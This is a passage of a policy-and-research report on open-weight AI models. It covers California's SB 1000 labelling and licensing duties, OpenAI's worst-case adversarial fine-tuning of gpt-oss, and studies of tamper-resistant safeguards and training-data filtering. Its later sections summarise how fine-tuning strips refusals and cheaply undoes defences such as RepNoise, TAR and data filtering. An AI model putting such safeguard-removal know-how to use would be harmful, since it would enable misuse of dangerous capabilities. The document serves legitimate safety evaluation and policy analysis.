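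| SB 1000 as enacted | A notice of the licensee's legal obligations | Terminate the authorisation or send a notice | 72 hours |

The June draft limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and added that providers didn't have to monitor anyone. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained the new wording as a way to fit common licensing practices. But a provider that knew of a violation still had to terminate the licence.

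The option of sending a notice was added to SB 1000 on August 21. The Assembly passed the bill 72–0 four days later, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, with immediate effect. By then, the old revocation duty had been in force for about two months. SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows.

### The final procedure

Under the enacted text:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it must notify the licensee of the licensee's obligations under the act.
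2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from discovering this to act. It can terminate the licensee's authorisation, or notify the licensee of the violation and of the reporting rule in step 4.
3. A licensee that receives this notice must either bring the system back into compliance or stop using it and offering it to others. It must tell the provider which it did within 96 hours of receiving the notice.
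4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General.

The act sets no deadline for step 4. It also states that providers don't have to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) interprets the 96-hour deadline as applying to fixing the system as well as reporting. The act's wording is less clear, but a licensee would presumably have to make a repair before reporting it.

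The act now does less to enforce a termination than a notice. The June draft required a terminated licensee to stop using the system. The enacted text requires this only of a licensee that "receives a notice", so a provider that terminates a licence would probably have to enforce the termination itself under copyright or contract law. SB 1000 also deleted the clause that let the state seek a court order against licensees, but a licensee that ignores a notice can still face the $5,000 penalty.

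### A known company and an anonymous downloader

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image model under Apache 2.0, with code that labels every picture. A photo-editing company builds a public app on the model and deletes the labelling code. The developer reads about the change on the company's blog at noon on a Monday.

The developer has until noon on Thursday to act. Apache 2.0 gives it no right to terminate the licence for this reason, so it sends a notice. If the notice arrives at the deadline, the company has until noon the following Monday to answer. If the company doesn't answer, the developer reports it to the Attorney General. The developer has then done everything the act requires, even if the app is still producing unlabelled pictures.

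Under the 2024 act, a developer with more than a million users would have had to revoke the licence by noon on Friday. Apache 2.0 doesn't permit revocation, so the developer would have faced a penalty of $5,000 a day for a change someone else made.

The state may not need the developer's report, because the photo company has probably become a covered provider itself by producing a publicly accessible system. If so, it must label its pictures whatever its supplier does. The report still helps the Attorney General find companies to investigate.

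Now suppose someone downloads the same model anonymously, deletes the labelling code and makes a fake photograph of a political candidate. The developer probably never hears about it, so it has nothing to act on. Even if the picture becomes famous and an expert traces it to the model, the developer still doesn't know which of its many licensees made it. Only the first step reaches this person, because the developer can presumably put the notice on the download page or beside the licence.

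The downloader may not have broken the act either. A system on a private computer isn't publicly accessible, so its user isn't a covered provider, and a licensee has to restore the labels only after receiving a notice. The fake photograph may be illegal under other laws, but the labelling rule doesn't cover the person most likely to want an unlabelled picture.

The act is harder to apply when a downloader uploads the altered weights under a pseudonym, because it doesn't define "identifiable". If the account accepts messages, a cautious developer would send a notice and tell the Attorney General if no one replies, but might have only a username to report.

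### Whether an open licence can end

On June 23, while the bill still required developers to terminate licences, GitHub, a large code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because people build on shared code only if nobody can later withdraw it. It also considered the requirement unnecessary, since the act already covered developers who modify and deploy a system.

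Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. (Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share.) He made three main arguments:

- The AI systems in wide use aren't free software. Most are thin interfaces to secret programs on a company's servers, and GitHub named no open system that the law would block.
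- Permissive licences such as MIT are irrevocable, but they let a distributor add terms of its own, which could include the ones California wanted.
- The GNU General Public License (GPL), which makes people share modified versions on the same terms, already ends automatically for anyone who violates it. It also provides that someone who can't satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation must stop distributing the software.

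Kühn's first argument applies to hosted products, but the clause mattered most to people who download weights. Most open-weight models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but the licences on their weights are just as hard to revoke.

The second argument is correct. An open developer could have written a licence that ends when someone removes the labels, at least for future releases. But a licence that restricts how people may modify the software is no longer open source, as a commenter pointed out in reply to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026).

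The GPL argument is the weakest. A GPL licence ends when the licensee breaks its terms, and removing a labelling function doesn't break them, since the licence lets people modify the program. The commenter likewise argued that a developer that terminated without a breach by the licensee would itself be breaking the agreement. Kühn's other clause resolves the conflict only by making everyone stop distributing the model, which is close to what the coalition feared.

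GitHub was therefore right that the June draft conflicted with standard open licences, but it overstated how broad the duty was. A provider had to act only when it knew that an identifiable licensee had broken the rules, and it did not have to search for violators.

WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify video evidence, sided with Kühn in an August 17 letter. It argued that terminating the licence was the only way to stop a licensee that had dropped the labels. Four days later, the legislature found another way by giving the licensee a legal duty of its own. WITNESS had good reason to worry about enforcement, but termination wouldn't have stopped anonymous downloaders either, because a developer can't terminate the licence of someone it can't identify.

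The coalition had recommended the EU's approach, which, according to GitHub, lets open developers simply inform users through documentation. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* recommends that signatories use their terms, usage policies or other documentation to promote a ban on removing marks, according to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm. California's first step resembles this, but the state kept the duties to respond to known violations and report licensees that don't comply. TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected in June that the bill made developers police their customers. Developers still have to do some of this policing, but only after they learn of a violation.

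### Labels that are hard to remove

The enacted text requires a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Anyone with the weights can delete the code that adds a label, or fine-tune the model until it stops producing a watermark, so on a strict reading nobody could publish the weights of an image model in California.

A narrower reading is more likely, because the phrase describes the label in a finished picture and the licensing clause deals separately with people who modify the system. A published model could satisfy the labelling rule if its pictures carried a durable watermark, even though someone could alter the model to make new pictures without one.

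The whole duty also applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The 2024 act attached similar words to the durability requirement, and SB 1000 moved them to the start of the clause, where they cover every requirement for the label. A publisher could argue that it has used the best label that works with open weights. The Attorney General could answer that a stronger one would have been feasible if the publisher had hosted the model. The act doesn't settle whether feasibility depends on how a developer chose to release its model.

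This requirement is hard to meet for hosted models too. The Assembly committee noted that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can strip watermarks fairly easily. People can also add a false watermark to a real photograph by passing it through an AI system. WITNESS said that Content Credentials, the leading labelling technology, are tied to a file's exact bytes, so even cropping a picture breaks them. It asked for a rule requiring a provider's system to attach a new, linked label after such an edit, but the enacted text doesn't include that rule.

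### No minimum number of users

SB 1000 deleted the threshold of one million users. A covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result would probably qualify. The act has no computing threshold for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties, whereas SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines both set high ones.

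Becker's reason was that labelling costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains one from scratch, but less so for the student, whose fine-tuning may have cost very little. A month of violations could cost the student $150,000. But small tools can do serious harm. The Assembly committee said open-source models had made it cheaper and easier to get apps that create fake nude images, and a threshold of a million users could exempt many of those apps.

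Every provider must also offer a free tool that checks content for its labels. The provider can direct users to someone else's tool, which helps small developers, but the link must be "clearly and conspicuously accessible through the user interface" of the AI system. Downloaded weights have no user interface. A link on the download page might be enough, though the act doesn't say so.

### Sites that host weights

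The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added a duty for download sites. From January 1, 2027, a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the required labels. SB 1000 did not change this clause, but it deleted the user threshold, which greatly increased the number of models that need labels and so the number that a site might have to remove.

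The act's definition of a hosting platform covers a site that offers an AI system's source code or weights for download "by a resident of the state", a phrase that could describe either the person downloading or the system's maker. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) takes it to mean that a Californian can download the files, which is the most sensible reading. On that reading, the definition would include Hugging Face and GitHub, and even a university's download page, because the act sets no minimum size.

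The word "knowingly" should protect a site that has never examined a particular model. Once someone sends the site convincing evidence that a model doesn't label its pictures, the site has to decide whether to remove the model, and it doesn't get the 96 hours that a licensee has to fix the problem. The per-day penalty rule doesn't mention hosting platforms, so a site's fines might grow more slowly than a provider's.

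It isn't clear how much a site would have to check. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, says the ban covers systems that "do not meet" the act's requirements for hidden labels. If that is right, a site might have to judge whether a label is difficult enough to remove. The statute refers only to a system that "does not place disclosures", which could mean that any genuine attempt at the required label is enough. Even that test is hard to apply to weights, because separate software often adds the label, and the same weights may produce labelled pictures in one program and unlabelled ones in another.

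The hosting duty covers one case that the licensing clause handles badly. If an anonymous user uploads a version of a model without its labelling, the original developer can't remove the file from someone else's site, but the site's operator can. This fits the principle that duties should fall on those with knowledge and control. The uploader can try another site, but removal makes the altered version harder for ordinary users to find.

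## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst modified version before release

A developer can't control a model after publishing its weights, but it can test the model beforehand as thoroughly as a developer that only hosts its model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on August 5, 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, it made dangerous versions of the model, kept them private, and measured what they could do. It published the weights after concluding that even these versions fell short of its threshold for severe risk.

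### Why OpenAI tested a version it would never release

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of the experiment, points out that this measures only the version the developer releases. A determined attacker will modify it. Since the developer can't recall the weights, it needs to know how dangerous a capable adversary could make the model.

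People can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the refusals don't justify releasing it if the worst modified version poses an unacceptable risk. If that risk is acceptable, it matters much less that the refusals can be removed.

The older method could be misleading. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above OpenAI's approximate human expert baseline of 20%.

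### The design

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known threats.

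The experiment covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train separate versions to be as capable as possible in each domain. They were imitating an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

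OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. It also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### The results

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the models with human experts on several biology tests.

| Biology test | Human score | Modified gpt-oss |
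|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the consensus | Below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

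The modified model was therefore good at answering questions and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's biology tests. The paper puts it one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, while the model card puts o3 first. The two documents report on slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point gap is too small to mean much.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

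In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model came within three points of o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI also had models attack five simulated networks, and none broke into any of them unaided. Most of the failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and more training on hacking didn't fix them.

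OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either domain.

### Absolute danger and added danger

OpenAI designed the experiment to answer two questions. The first, about absolute danger, was whether someone could turn this model into one with High capability. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing it would give people much that they couldn't already get from other open models. OpenAI answered no to both, though Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a little biological capability.

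The answers will sometimes differ. A model could be well below High but far ahead of every other open model, so publishing it would add a lot of capability, though not yet at a severe level. A model could also reach High after another company had published an equally capable one, so releasing it would add little even though the capability was dangerous.

The second answer also depends on what rivals publish. When SecureBio did its assessment, DeepSeek's model was the strongest open one available, and the modified gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still working, and both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. Their release lowered the estimated marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss within weeks, without making gpt-oss any safer.

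Wallace and colleagues also consider absolute risk because open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small increases. If every developer assessed only how much risk its release added beyond existing open models, each release could look harmless compared with the one before.

OpenAI's comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival models the same malicious training. But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so more people can run it than could run a much larger model with the same score.

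### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and the evaluation group METR to review its methods. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One result was TroubleshootingBench, which uses lab procedures that a model couldn't have memorised from the internet.

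METR (2025) later published its own account, which OpenAI had the right to approve under a nondisclosure agreement. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for counting a model as High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them.

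This is a serious gap, because the result depends on o3 being below the High threshold. According to METR, o3 was close to that threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 or somewhat less so, but they can't check how far below the threshold either model was.

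### The assumed adversary

The hypothetical adversary's budget of several million dollars was generous for a model of this size. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The adversary could therefore have paid for the entire training run, and was supposed to lack mainly the expertise to carry it out.

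The same budget covers a smaller share of a larger model's training compute. An adversary with $1 million to $10 million could afford between 1% and 10% of the computing in a $100 million training run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. A developer that fears misuse by a hostile government would have to test against a much bigger budget than OpenAI did.

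The biology threshold concerns novices, who couldn't do this training themselves but could download a version that someone more skilled had made, perhaps for a legitimate purpose. METR notes that its review excluded one such case, in which a biology startup extensively retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on.

Developers rarely spell out such assumptions. Zhang proposes describing the adversary before testing begins, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, data and money fairly well but sets no time limit. Time matters a good deal for published weights because an attacker can keep trying for years.

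### How long the result lasts

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools and training methods of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, and that better data and tools might have drawn more ability from the model. Anyone with the weights can apply later methods to them.

Cheaper computing could also increase the risk. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts would deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live system, but might be practical for a well-resourced attacker privately searching public code for flaws.

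Besides fine-tuning a model, people can merge it with another model, remove parts of it or compress it, and Casper and colleagues note that each of these changes can weaken safety. Testing every combination would cost too much, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip, so a "worst-case" test covers only the worst version that the developer managed to make.

The risk that better methods will overturn the result for gpt-oss has probably shrunk in one respect, because far stronger open models now exist and attackers have less reason to work on this one. Those stronger models need their own tests and may be less likely to pass them. OpenAI's reassuring results on hacking can't be applied to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exploited most of the vulnerabilities in Moonshot's tests.

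### Cost, and what happens when a model fails

A company that can afford a $100 million training run can also spend a few million dollars attacking the resulting model. For a smaller developer, imitating an attacker with a seven-figure budget could cost as much as training the model did. The developer would also need biologists and security experts, and few small teams have OpenAI's training methods. A weak attempt would cost less but would make the model look safer than it is.

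Small developers could share tests and specialist evaluators. They could also skip the most expensive work when their model is clearly far below the frontier, since even a skilled adversary is unlikely to turn a weak model into a leading one with a little extra training.

If a model fails the test, its developer can host it instead of releasing the weights. OpenAI was already hosting ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology at its launch in July 2025, three weeks before gpt-oss. A developer could also remove the dangerous ability and repeat the test, or open access in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that holding a model back can be temporary, because a model may become less risky as society's defences improve.

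A failed test doesn't bind other developers, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Zhang adds that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for acting on a worrying result. The developer therefore decides for itself whether to release, after spending heavily on a model it wants to publish. That makes OpenAI's undisclosed threshold harder to accept, since a company could quietly relax its criteria when a result was inconvenient.

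Wallace and colleagues expected the problem to become harder. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and safe releases would need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for particular tasks.

### Who else has published such a test

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models from 2025, one per organisation, and only OpenAI's described testing a tampered version. The reports for Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 didn't mention such tests, and neither did those for the image and video models in the survey. Developers may have run tests without reporting them. Most of these models also came out before gpt-oss, so the survey is better evidence of normal practice in 2025 than of whether anyone followed OpenAI's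 example.

The clearest case of a developer following OpenAI's approach is Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded American startup. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company released Inkling, an open-weight model under the same licence as gpt-oss, on July 15, 2026. The company fine-tuned Inkling to find its worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI with the framework. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cyberattacks and Apollo Research on loss of control. NVIDIA, which documents Inkling for its customers, adds that the evaluations included versions with their refusals suppressed.

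Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, on the grounds that it wasn't at the frontier. This mainly answers the marginal question. The company also looked beyond test scores and considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro measure the effect of leaving out material about cyberattacks, but not what an adversary could make by training the published weights further.

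Meta (2026) published a detailed safety report on its Muse Spark model in April, but Meta cleared the model for release in its own Meta AI product and relied partly on that product's safeguards, which wouldn't protect a downloaded copy. Mistral had published no dangerous-capability tests by mid-2025.

### Whether regulators accept the test in place of monitoring

Official bodies recommend worst-case testing, but the laws in California, New York and the EU don't let a developer use it to avoid duties that apply after release. The UK AI Security Institute calls this testing "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, but its advice has no legal force. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for an open model requires studying it under malicious fine-tuning, but researchers still don't know how to do this rigorously.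 Without an agreed method, a regulator would have trouble setting a pass mark.

The EU comes closest to accepting a test like OpenAI's as sufficient, because signatories to its Code of Practice can base much of their risk assessment on a worst-case test. Özcan and colleagues interpret the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to take precautions before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. But signatories must still monitor and report serious incidents, and an experiment like OpenAI's would not cover two of the four risks they have to assess.

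A good reason to keep the monitoring duty is that a test only predicts what people will be able to do with a model, and reports of actual misuse are one of the few ways to discover that the prediction was wrong. Since the Code requires only "appropriate" monitoring, a developer with a strong test result could argue that lighter monitoring is enough. The AI Office would have to decide whether to agree.

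## Filtered training data and tamper-resistant safeguards: can open weights meet a robustness standard?

OpenAI could justify publishing gpt-oss because even the modified versions fell short of its danger threshold. A developer with a more dangerous model would need safeguards that survive modification. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for such safeguards, but nobody has yet shown one that withstands an attacker with the weights, the right data and a modest budget. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In the models researchers have tested, an attacker who has that material can undo the filtering with less than $100 of computing.

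### The double-standard objection

Advocates of open models can object that a robustness rule applies a double standard. Users get past the safeguards on hosted models too, yet those models stay on the market. An open-weight model has to withstand someone who can change its weights, which is a much harder test, so it fails where a hosted model passes.

The objection is right about hosted models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks still work even on heavily protected ones. Input filters can greatly reduce how often jailbreaks succeed, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says the filters are unlikely to stop every attack.

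The usual reply is that a host can find a flaw, patch it and close the account that exploited it. This reply is convincing when the question is how far a failure spreads. A jailbreak for a hosted model has to be used through the host's servers, so a patch stops everyone who has learned it. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and post the result publicly, and no patch will reach those copies.

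The reply is less convincing about how soon a failure ends. A host has to notice a jailbreak before patching it, and a careful user who asks for little and tells nobody may keep using one for a long time. A patch also cannot take back an answer the model has already given. A regulator should therefore give a host credit only for the monitoring and repairs it carries out.

Judging an open-weight model against someone who can modify its weights also isn't arbitrary, because publishing the weights lets anyone modify them. The objection would hold if regulators ignored successful attacks on hosted models but counted the same harm against open ones.

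### Early defences that failed when others tested them

Most safeguards inside open-weight models are refusals, which developers train into a model after it has learned the dangerous material. Researchers often measure how durable such a safeguard is by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove it. Each step updates the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

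In 2024 two research groups reported defences that withstood far more fine-tuning than ordinary refusals do. One, called RepNoise, trained a model so that harmful questions produced something close to random noise in its internal activity. In its developers' tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The other was Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Tamirisa and colleagues first scrambled a model's knowledge of weapons in a similar way, then trained it against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the scrambling would last. They reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and called TAR the first method robust under the tests they considered.

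In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the RepNoise and TAR developers' own tests on the models those developers had released. For RepNoise, they repeated the same attack five times, changing only the random order of the training data. In two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the version without the defence. TAR also failed when they varied the randomness. Small changes to the training software or the wording of the test prompts could also make a large difference. Qi and colleagues allowed that both methods might still make attacks harder for some attackers, but thought the original tests had overstated their durability.

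The same gap between claims and retests exists across the field. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most for defences added after training. Tse and colleagues add that "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model, tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

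The broadest retest is Hossain, Kowal and colleagues' *TamperBench* (2026), which covered 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. The researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering to find the attacker's best settings. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general test, since a broken model that agrees to everything is little use to an attacker. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

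After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five with added defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it badly damaged the model, which scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended version. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as models with 8 billion. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened some models' refusals, so a business could remove a safeguard by accident.

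Hossain and colleagues tested only defences meant to make a model refuse. They didn't test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested that approach by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed documents that seemed to be about biological threats.

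The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase with more specialised material. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents from the final phase and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

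The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they also built stricter versions. On one, which hid the list of choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

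O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering is therefore a good protection against users removing safeguards by accident.

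Filtering training data doesn't protect against a user who supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

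How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be less useful with a search tool than one that has it, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may also be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

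Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. It can remove precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It has been much less effective against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Hacking skills are difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders use many of the same ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, was still good at hacking after Moonshot's filtering. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

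O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by also training models on false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### The best results of 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026) later tried a more precise filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens about medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to undo this as to undo a standard unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The benefit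 of filtering therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject, the filter and the test.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second measure in *DETER*. They also used medicine as the stand-in, and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

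They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering with reverse steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

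The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for larger ones. The method did little damage to general knowledge but more to knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. But every model eventually regained what it had lost, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance*, because they measured how well a model answered questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text.

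The least encouraging result concerns protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere tested how well this works by training models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

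Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance otherwise. The effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data.

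### Cheap computing and expensive data

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Someone who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra computing is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. Kim (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Problem* that the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one at the end of the attack, so a complete recovery might cost more.

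The harder part for an attacker may be finding data to train on. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. But this protection varies by subject. For example, most of the relevant data on viral proteins is already public. An attacker can also share a dataset after assembling it, or publish the retrained model.

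Attacks will probably become cheaper over time. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calculates how strong a safeguard must be if it is meant to delay attackers. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of *r* each year, a safeguard that should still cost *B* dollars to undo after *t* years must cost *B* × *r*^*t* dollars to undo today.

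The essay uses two rates for how quickly attacks get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year from better chips alone and about 4.2 times a year with better training methods included. To keep the cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today at the slower rate, or about $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate may be too pessimistic, because a better way to train new models won't necessarily make it cheaper to retrain an old one.

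Larger models should cost more to attack. The essay's author knew of no measurements of this when it appeared, but some now exist. In the protein experiments, the cost of recovery rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If the $50 for *Deep Ignorance* grew in the same way, undoing a similar filter in a model with three trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost about $22,000. This is a very rough guess, because it extends a trend in small protein models to a language model a thousand times larger. Kimi also probably uses only part of its network for each token, which would make fine-tuning cheaper. A cost of $22,000 might deter an amateur, but not a well-funded group.

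### Gaps in the science

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems cover every stage of a model's life, from preparing its training data to tracing copies of it.

| Area | Problems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | A reliable way to predict which abilities a filter will prevent, especially in large models and across languages |
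| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | A defence that outlasts independent testing, and one that still works when users supply documents |
| Tampering tests | 4 | An agreed set of attacks, a common unit of resistance, and a way to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | 3 | A practical halfway arrangement that attackers can't easily reverse |
| Tracing models | 3 | Marks that survive ordinary modification, and methods that can trace merged models |

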